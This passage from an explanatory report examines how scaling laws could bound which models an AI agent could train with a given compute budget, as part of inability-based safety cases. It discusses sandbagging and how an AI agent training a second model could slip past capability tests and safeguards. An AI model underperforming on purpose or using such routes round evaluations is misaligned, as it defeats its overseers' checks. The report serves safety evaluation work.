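# Using scaling laws to bound which models an AI could train within a compute budget

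## The claim: what a model cannot do, and what it could train another model to do

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. Until about 2025, this was developers' main argument for releasing large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. They tested a new model for skills such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and released it after it failed the tests. The argument has a gap if the model can access computing power, because it may be able to train another model that has the dangerous skill it lacks.

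Scaling laws offer a way to narrow the gap. They are fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its data or its training computation. If such a formula can set a rough upper limit on how capable a model anyone could train with a given amount of computation, a developer can ask whether that limit is below the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

### How training works

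A language model consists of numbers called parameters (or weights), often hundreds of billions of them, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. The model processes text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. In pretraining, a developer starts with random parameters, feeds the model trillions of tokens, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the predictions slightly better. The average error of the predictions is called the loss. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

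Post-training is what the developer does to the parameters after pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with a trillion parameters that is pretrained on web text with 1e26 FLOP and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication, and 1e26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

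Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further instead of starting from random parameters, so a few hours of fine-tuning can build on someone else's months of pretraining. Distillation is another shortcut. A student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model and picks up some of the teacher's skill, often with far less compute than it took to train the teacher.

### How developers build an inability argument

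Inability arguments are usually part of a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and Buhl and colleagues want AI developers to write them too. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of the harm (inability), that restrictions such as monitoring would stop it (control), that it behaves well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it (deference). The paper compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In the case of inability, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond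 is safe even if the door is unlocked.

The construction starts with the developer naming an unacceptable outcome, such as terrorists using the system to develop a bioweapon. A red team, whose job is to think like the attacker, then lists strategies that would lead to that outcome, such as asking a chatbot for a detailed cookbook. Testing these strategies directly would be dangerous, so the red team designs a proxy task, a safe task that the model should be able to do if it could carry out the strategy. For the bioweapon, Clymer and colleagues suggest scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For a system that might copy itself across the internet and earn money, they suggest using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs.

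A failed test is weak evidence on its own that a model lacks a skill, since the model may have the skill and not show it. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of the task and tests it again. If the model still fails, the developer can conclude that the skill is missing, provided that fine-tuning would have brought it out. Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers do not understand well when this condition holds. There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may be able to do the task by a method the demonstrators never used. The red team may also have overlooked a strategy a real attacker, or the system itself, would find.

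Clymer and colleagues answer these doubts with a margin of safety. The red team builds easier versions of the dangerous task, and the developer shows that the model succeeds only at versions much easier than the real one. If the margin is wide, they think this argument can be strong enough on its own. But they don't expect it to keep working, because a system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

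*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to hacking. Its top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Beneath that claim are risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. The developer examines at least the easiest of these, reasoning that a model unable to help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. In the worked example, a technical person without security expertise wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which require retrieving a hidden string of characters from a test system. The model fails the safety case if its help allows the non-expert to perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

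The template also lists defeaters, which are ways the case could turn out to be wrong. For example, a nation state with a private database of vulnerabilities could fine-tune the model on it more effectively than any evaluator could, so Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds. They also consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Fine-tuning should expose it unless the model has made a sudden jump in capability. They propose to look for such jumps by tracking how loss and test scores change with size and compute across a model family, which is already a modest use of scaling laws in an inability argument.

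### The route through a second model

In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the developer must show both that the model fails the proxy tasks when tested and that it will stay incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns and people modify it. A model that keeps training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors might infer steps it had been missing. If the weights are public, someone can train the model in a new skill.

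Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to support this subclaim. The developer can keep testing after release, which helps only while the weights are secure. Or the developer can forecast capability by extrapolating its relation to training compute, then show that a comfortable margin remains. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for additional training equal to 10% of pretraining compute, beyond which the developer has to write a new safety case. For their example system, the buffer is 1e25 FLOP, or about $20 million at $3 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

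All of this assumes that the extra training goes into the model under test. But a model that works as an agent (the builder model), with a command line and some rented chips, can train a different one (the built model). The builder's parameters don't change, so the red team's scores remain correct, and a developer who repeats the tests each week will get much the same results. The new skill is in the built model's weights. The 10% buffer doesn't help either, because it limits how far one model may move from the state in which evaluators tested it, and the built model was never in that state.

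Read strictly, Clymer and colleagues' definitions already cover a model that trains another model. An inability argument must hold even if the system runs on an unmonitored server with substantial computing resources. They also attribute a catastrophe to a deployment if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without AI systems that are part of the deployment or originate from it. A developer who tests only the original model has therefore supported only part of the claim.

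An evaluator could also set a proxy task, giving the builder some chips and asking it to train a model that passes a test for dangerous capabilities. Such experiments are informative, but they aren't enough on their own. Each full attempt uses up the budget, and a failure shows only that this attempt failed. A success would produce a dangerous model. A bound based on compute avoids these problems, but it requires assumptions about how far compute determines capability.

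### The claim in symbols

M is the builder model and B is its compute budget in FLOP. At $3 per H100-hour, a small budget of $30 buys about 1.4e19 FLOP, a middle budget of $10,000 buys about 4.7e21, and a large budget of $2 million buys about 1e24. S is the set of starting materials, which includes the data and code M can obtain, the weights it can download and the teachers it can query.

A recipe is a full specification of a training run, including the initial parameters, the architecture, the choice and order of the data, the training objective and the stopping point. Let Reach(M, B, S) be the set of all models that M could produce from S, by any recipe, at a total cost of at most B. Let c(N) be the capability of a model N at the dangerous task, and T the threshold at which the danger begins. The claim is then:

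> For every model N in Reach(M, B, S), c(N) < T.

In words, whatever the builder does with this budget and these materials, it cannot end up with a model that reaches the danger threshold.

The set grows when any of its three arguments grows. A larger budget allows longer runs, and a more skilful builder wastes less of it on failed experiments. Adding to S can have an abrupt effect, because if S contains downloadable weights that already reach T, the claim is false even at a budget of zero. S also changes as developers publish new models and methods, so the claim needs a date. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges a related problem with its proposal to regulate developers of models that need more than 1e25 FLOP to train, which is that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time.

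M is the hardest of the three to specify, because nobody can list everything that a given model would think of trying. A cautious developer can leave M out and ask which models an ideal builder could train with B and S. That set contains Reach(M, B, S), so any bound on it also holds for Reach(M, B, S). The bound is pessimistic, because it is the same for a clumsy builder as for an expert one.

The claim is hard to establish mostly because it says "for every". It covers recipes that nobody has published or thought of, and a single recipe that works makes it false. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar point about tests of existing models. Success on a test proves that a model has a capability, but failure proves little because further training or better tools may let the model succeed. The paper cites GPT-4 Turbo,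 an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Training recipes can surprise people in the same way. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of recipes that people have already tried, so it estimates what good practice achieves, and a new recipe could do better. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that dangerous capabilities could arise with total compute held constant, if algorithms improve. This is a serious objection to any bound in raw FLOP, though how serious depends on the budget. The small budget is about seven million times smaller than the 1e26 FLOP in Buhl and colleagues' example, so a builder starting from random parameters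 would need an extraordinary algorithmic advance to make up the difference. A builder that starts from downloaded weights or a strong teacher has much less to make up.

T also needs care, because evaluators mostly design proxy tasks for general assistants, and a built model may be very narrow. A model that designs proteins could fail every question in a written biology test and still help someone make a weapon. The claim is meaningful only if c(N) measures the dangerous skill in whatever form a built model might have it.

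Nobody will be able to establish a claim about every possible recipe with certainty. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the claims in their template are binary and suggest attaching probabilities to them. Here that means estimating the chance that at least one model in the set reaches T. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment. The acceptable chance that a dangerous model is within reach could be somewhat higher, because a catastrophe also requires the builder to make the model and someone or something to use it.

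### Inability arguments in 2026

In biology, the leading developers largely gave up the simple inability argument in 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, traces this change from May to August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and pointed instead to safeguards: filters against harmful outputs, and security to stop extremists from stealing the weights. The post's author doubts several of the security claims.

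Warnings about hacking capabilities followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of two versions of one model, warned that without safeguards, misuse of the model's cyber capabilities could cause serious damage. For Fable 5, the generally released version, Anthropic had a weaker model answer queries on some topics. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, one level above the "High" rating it had given earlier models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, confirmed that the new model had reached the Critical level.

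An inability argument can reasonably lapse once the developer cannot rule out that the model has the dangerous capability. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a British government commentary on the cyber template, advises that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, well before anyone demonstrates the harm. The institute also expects arguments based on safeguards to keep relying on some inability claims. For instance, a developer whose filters stop people from misusing a model still has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

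Claims that a model lacks a capability still hold mainly at the higher thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic holds that judgement "with some uncertainty", and reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. This also matters for a bound on the models an AI could train, because a developer cannot compare a predicted capability with a threshold T that has not been stated.

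AI research is the domain closest to the builder's task, and developers' positions on it differ from model to model. OpenAI's November system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), places Astra at the High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol below it, so OpenAI still makes an inability claim for Sol. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers. Outside reviewers have questioned such claims. Anthropic had earlier argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported this argument, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and problematic framing.

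The dispute intensified in November, when Anthropic again decided that its newest model had not crossed the automated-research threshold. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9.

Even a sound claim that a model cannot do frontier research would not settle what it could train another model to do, since fine-tuning a downloaded model takes far less skill than advancing the field. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that it had added safeguards related to the development of frontier language models. But safeguards on a model do not carry over to the models it trains. A filter that blocks the first model's answers about pathogens does not block answers from a second model running on a rented server, so a developer who relies on safeguards also needs to know what its model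 could train.

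## From a budget to a predicted loss

Scaling laws take a budget in FLOP, but a builder model's budget is in money or chip-hours. Simple arithmetic converts either to FLOP. A scaling law then predicts the lowest loss anyone could reach within that budget by training a model from random parameters. This prediction is the from-scratch estimate.

### From dollars to FLOP

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, uses the standard formula:

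> training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is how many operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts it close to 1e15 FLOP per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers (Nvidia's data sheet gives 989 trillion). Utilisation is the share of that speed a real training run achieves. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips wait for data to move through memory and some calculations can't start until others finish.

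At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 989e12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4e18 FLOP in an hour. At $3 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.7e17 FLOP. The small budget of $30 pays for 10 H100-hours and 1.4e19 FLOP. The middle budget of $10,000 pays for about 3,300 hours and 4.7e21 FLOP. The large budget of $2 million pays for about 670,000 hours and 9.5e23 FLOP, or roughly 1e24.

Three dollars an hour is close to the market price of an H100, which rented for $2.95 on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices vary by measure, however. In mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers who commit for a year have paid less. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-market research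 firm SemiAnalysis, gives a price of $2.35 for March 2026. At current prices, using newer chips would not greatly change how much compute a budget buys. Nvidia's B200 costs $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as an H100, and by Nvidia's specifications it is only about 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic.

A budget in dollars goes out of date faster than a budget in FLOP. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, so by then $10,000 bought more than twice as much computation.

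A safe bound should also account for how much compute a good engineer could get for the same money. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's peak speed. If the builder also reached 60% utilisation and paid $2.35 per GPU-hour, it would get nearly four times as many FLOP per dollar, and the middle budget would buy about 1.8e22 FLOP. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers raises the FLOP count for a given budget. Few builders would manage all of this at once, but a factor of four is a reasonable allowance when the budget is in dollars. It is unnecessary if the developer sets the budget in FLOP.

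### What else the budget has to pay for

The final training run uses only part of a builder's compute budget. The builder will probably try several recipes at a small scale first, and some runs will crash or go badly. It may also use compute to generate training data and to do its own thinking.

Generating data can take a lot of compute. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, one multiplication and one addition. Generating 7.5 billion tokens with a model of 6 billion parameters therefore takes about 9e19 FLOP, more than six times the small budget. The builder's own inference, meaning the computation it uses to read and write while it works, takes less. If the builder uses 100 billion parameters for each token and processes 10 million tokens of code, logs and reasoning, its inference takes about 2e18 FLOP, which is a seventh of the small budget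 and a negligible part of the middle one.

Regulators count computation differently from how it should be counted for a safety bound. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer checking whether its model falls in the most heavily regulated class must include the computation that produced any non-public synthetic data. If it generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. It may leave out failed experiments and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. The Commission is measuring the computation that went into a finished model, while a safety bound has to cover any model the builder could get within its budget. Failed experiments use up some of that budget, but a teacher model that someone else has already trained adds nothing to the builder's training bill. This is one reason why an estimate that assumes training from scratch can greatly understate how capable a model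 the builder could get.

A bound for an ideal builder assumes no waste and puts the whole budget into a single successful run.

### Limits that FLOP do not measure

A builder can have enough FLOP for a training run and still be unable to carry it out, for example because the chips have too little memory. Training with Adam, the usual method for adjusting parameters, takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to hold gradients and running averages as well as the parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 0.3 billion parameters needs about 5 gigabytes and fits easily. One with 6 billion needs about 100 gigabytes, so the builder needs a second chip or memory-saving techniques. One with 96 billion needs about 1.5 terabytes, or at least 20 chips, before counting the memory for intermediate results.

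Time also limits what a builder can train. A server with eight H100s would use up the small budget in 75 minutes, the middle one in about 17 days, and the large one in more than nine years. To use the large budget in a month, the builder would need something like 1,000 chips. A builder that has eight H100s for a single day can do only about 2.7e20 FLOP, however much money it has.

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because the model has to adjust its parameters to one batch of text before it can process the next. Developers can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text helps less and less. The research group Epoch AI calls this speed limit the latency wall, and estimates that it would cap runs of up to nine months at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. That is millions of times more than the large budget, but the latency wall could still matter for a builder trying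 to finish a big run in a few hours.

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text. Training at the large budget would take 1.7 trillion tokens, well under 1% of that, so all three runs would have enough ordinary text. Text about a specialised skill could be much scarcer.

Chips may also be unavailable. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand rentals had sold out for every type of GPU. All these limits reduce the set of models the builder could train, so a bound that ignores them is still valid. A developer who wants to use them to tighten the bound has to show that they will hold for as long as the builder is running.

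### The scaling law and its history

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as model size, data and compute grow, and concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train a larger model. In their fits, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much data.

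Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters that was trained with about the same compute on far less text.

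The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan's group counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that turns each token into a form the model can process, which made up a large share of the small models they studied. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) simulated Hoffmann's law using Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. So Kaplan's group had carefully measured a trend that held only for small models, and people extrapolated it too far.

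Hoffmann's law gives the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

> L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because part of any text can't be predicted from what came before. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on too little text. Fitting the law means choosing the five constants so that the formula matches the measured losses as closely as possible.

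Hoffmann's published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to check them but didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five runs that had very little text for their size and fitted the law to the other 240:

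> L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

In the original fit, Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting software stopped before it reached the best answer. The paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a data set of 100 billion tokens. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann's other two methods did, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

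### Splitting the budget between size and data

A larger model and a longer run both cost compute, so the builder has to trade one against the other. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. Training on D tokens therefore costs about:

> C ≈ 6ND

This formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission rarely matters. Erben and colleagues checked the formula against a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found a difference of about 6%. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N should include only the parameters in use.

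With C fixed, choosing N also fixes D, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a formula with one unknown, and setting its derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

> αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. Solving for the two quantities gives:

> N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

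With the refitted constants, G is about 0.12 and the exponents are 0.513 for N and 0.487 for D. For the middle budget, C/6 is 7.9e20. Raising that to the power 0.513 gives about 5.2e10, and multiplying by G gives roughly 6 billion parameters. A model of that size can train on about 130 billion tokens within the budget.

| Budget | FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
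|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ($30) | 1.4e19 | 0.3 billion | 7.5 billion | 24 | 2.86 |
| Middle ($10,000) | 4.7e21 | 6 billion | 130 billion | 21 | 2.19 |
| Large ($2 million) | 1e24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 1.96 |

A loss of 2.86 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick from 17 equally likely ones (e^2.86 ≈ 17). A loss of 2.19 corresponds to about 9 equally likely tokens, and 1.96 to about 7. With unlimited compute, the law predicts about 6. These numbers apply to the text and token vocabulary that Hoffmann's team used, so they aren't directly comparable with losses on another data set.

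For models that split the budget in the best way, the law simplifies to a function of compute alone:

> L(C) ≈ 1.82 + 1.04 × (C/1.4e19)^−0.178

The part of the loss above 1.82 shrinks by about a third each time compute grows tenfold, and halving it takes about 49 times as much compute. The predicted loss is therefore fairly insensitive to the size of the budget. If the builder spends half of the middle budget on failed experiments, the predicted loss rises only from 2.19 to about 2.24. If good engineering gets the builder nearly four times as many FLOP for the same $10,000, the predicted loss falls to about 2.11.

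The predicted loss also depends only weakly on how the budget is split between parameters and data. A middle-budget model with twice the ideal number of parameters and half the ideal amount of data would have a loss only about 0.01 higher. A builder therefore doesn't need much expertise to get close to the best split, and a developer shouldn't count on the builder getting it wrong.

Companies often choose a very uneven split because small models are cheap to run. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3e23 FLOP. That is about 27 times the middle budget, yet the refitted law predicts a loss of about 2.27, slightly worse than the middle budget's 2.19. This comparison is only rough, because at 60,000 tokens per parameter the formula is far outside the range of its data. A bound has to be based on the split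 that gives the best model, even if that model would be expensive to run, because we can't assume that a builder would choose an uneven split.

### How uncertain the predictions are

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their constants by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from their data, allowing repeats, refitted the law, and did this 4,000 times. The standard errors were 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent. A and B were much less certain, with B at 2085 ± 1293. The errors partly cancel, though, because a fit with a larger B tends to have a larger corresponding exponent.

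Hoffmann's paper put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455, an interval so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered 115 data points independently and found a similar interval, about 0.045 wide. The central estimate was again about 0.5, which still supported the advice to scale size and data together.

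The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is still quite uncertain. For runs of 1e26 FLOP or more, the refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted a different formula, which treats a model's width and depth separately, to the open Pythia models and got 60 ± 38. The best ratio may also depend on data quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek that found that higher-quality text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. This uncertainty matters little for a safety bound, because the loss changes so little near the best split. At the middle budget, using 60 tokens per parameter instead of 21 raises the predicted loss by less than 0.01.

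The level of the curve at large budgets matters more. The small-budget and middle-budget models are within the range of sizes and data that Hoffmann's team trained, but the large-budget model has about six times as many parameters as the largest of those models and more than three times as much text. Chinchilla itself took about 6e23 FLOP, so this isn't a wild extrapolation, but the fits' predictions start to differ. Hoffmann's original constants, without the rounding, predict losses of 2.86, 2.17 and 1.90 for the three budgets. The refit gives almost the same losses for the first two budgets, but 1.96 for the large one. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back in, their constants imply about 2.00 for the large budget.

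When the loss is already close to E, even a gap of 0.06 is significant. On the refitted curve, lowering the loss from 1.96 to 1.90 takes about 20 times as much compute. A cautious developer would use the lowest plausible loss prediction, since the danger is that the model turns out better than expected.

Bootstrapping also can't show whether the formula itself is right, because it assumes the formula has the correct shape and measures only how much the constants would change with a different sample of similar runs. The five excluded runs are one reason for caution. Some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why. Kaplan's exponent is another, because it described the small models well but led to poor recommendations for big ones.

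### What a fitted law cannot rule out

Even a perfect fit would leave the logical problem that a new recipe could do better than the ones behind the curve.

Let L_fit(C) be the loss the law predicts for compute C, and L*(C) the lowest loss that any recipe could reach with the same compute. Then, apart from errors in the fit:

> L*(C) ≤ L_fit(C)

The best possible recipe is at least as good as the known one, so the scaling law gives an upper bound on L*(C). The safety claim needs a lower bound. Equivalently, the law gives an upper bound on the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the curve passes through a loss of 2.19 at 4.7e21 FLOP, then 4.7e21 FLOP is enough to reach that loss, but the curve does not rule out a better method that needs only 1e21 FLOP.

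A scaling law, like an athletics record, doesn't prove that nobody can do better. Usain Bolt's record proves that a human can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but not that this is the limit. A scaling law is weaker evidence of a limit than a world record, because most laws describe one team's standard training recipe from one year, and that recipe may not have been the best available even then.

Gopher shows how the mistake could happen. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5e23 FLOP. The refitted law predicts a loss of about 2.00 for such a model, and it also predicts that a better split between parameters and tokens would reach that loss with half the compute. Someone in 2021 might have concluded that a model this good needs the full 5e23 FLOP. The better split required no new chip or architecture, but some of the best-funded researchers in the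 field had missed it.

E is an uncertain estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. Some floor exists, because text contains things that no model could predict, such as the outcome of a coin toss in a story, but nobody knows where it is. Hoffmann's fit put E at 1.69, the refit at 1.82, and the refit with all 245 runs at 1.89. A loss of 1.85 would be unremarkable according to the first fit and impossible according to the last. E is also fitted to one recipe, so it may include weaknesses of that recipe that more parameters and text wouldn't fix.

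The law also describes the average loss on a broad mixture of text. A builder that wants a single skill can train a model only on relevant material, and that model might do much better at the skill than a general model trained with the same budget.

The scaling law is still useful evidence. Thousands of skilled people have had strong commercial reasons to find training recipes that beat it, and we can measure how far they have succeeded. A developer can shift the curve to allow for better algorithms and add a margin for surprises. The result is a forecast of what builders will achieve, so it should come with a probability. If the forecast is wrong, it will be because someone found a recipe unlike those it was based on, which is more likely when the builder is itself a very capable researcher.

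### Limits on what a model can store

Some results about how much information fits into a model's parameters come close to true limits. The strictest applies however the model is trained. If a model stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, it cannot hold more than 16 bits of information per parameter, because there aren't enough different settings of the parameters to record more.

Real models seem to hold much less. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. They generated the facts at random, so they knew exactly how many bits of knowledge the biographies contained and could work out how many each model had learned. Well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter, but they had to see each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, models stored closer to 1 bit per parameter.

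In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, but they were measuring facts that a model could recall from ordinary sentences. Both figures come from experiments on particular kinds of model, so they are less certain than the counting argument. They are better evidence of a limit than a loss curve is, because in both experiments the models stopped storing more even when training continued.

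However, these limits rule out very little. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the small-budget model could hold about 140 megabytes, the middle one 2.8 gigabytes and the large one 43 gigabytes. A long book is about a megabyte of plain text, and good compression reduces that to perhaps a quarter. Even at 1 to 2 bits per parameter, the small-budget model could hold roughly 150 to 300 books. The $30 also pays for enough compute to train it on 300 books about 100 times each.

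A developer could safely say that the small-budget model will not have memorised all of English Wikipedia, which takes up more than a gigabyte even under the best compression. It would be much harder to argue that the knowledge behind a dangerous skill doesn't fit into a few hundred books. A storage limit might help if the danger came from a huge collection of specific facts, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. But the builder could keep that collection on a disk and train the model to search it.

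## From predicted loss to a dangerous capability

A scaling law predicts a loss of 2.19 for the middle budget, but nobody can tell from that number whether the model could find a flaw in a piece of software. The safety claim concerns c(N), the built model's capability at the dangerous task, so the developer also has to predict a test score from loss or compute. Researchers have mostly studied this step on harmless benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) because thousands of models already have scores on them.

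### Predicting a score from a loss

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predict scores in two steps. They first apply Hoffmann's formula to the task loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the correct answers of a particular benchmark. They then convert the task loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

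> Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score the curve allows, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets the steepness and is negative, so the score rises as loss falls. A weak model is on the flat bottom part of the curve, where a lower loss barely changes the score, while near the middle a small drop in loss raises the score a lot.

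The constants were fitted to a "ladder" of 16 small models: four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text. The whole ladder took 5.2e21 FLOP, slightly more than the middle budget. The fitted equations were then used to predict the scores of two much larger models, one of which took about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. On two sets of school science questions, the large models did better than predicted, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety bound because it underestimates what a model can do.

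Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, think the detour through loss does harm, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. Their formula goes straight from compute C to accuracy Q, rescaled so that guessing scores zero:

> −log Q = A / C^α

If α were 0.2, for example, a model with a score of 30% would reach 47% with ten times the compute and 62% with a hundred times. The Apple team trained 130 models, fitted the law to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and predicted the scores of larger runs. The average relative error was about 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-step method. Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse, with errors of more than 30 points when they skipped the loss. But the Apple team's test was much easier, because it kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed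 and predicted at most 6.7 times beyond its data.

### How often the predictions fail

Scores on many tasks don't follow a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to fit. Small changes in the set-up could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed an irregular curve in one group's experiments and a clean one in another's. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data looked better.

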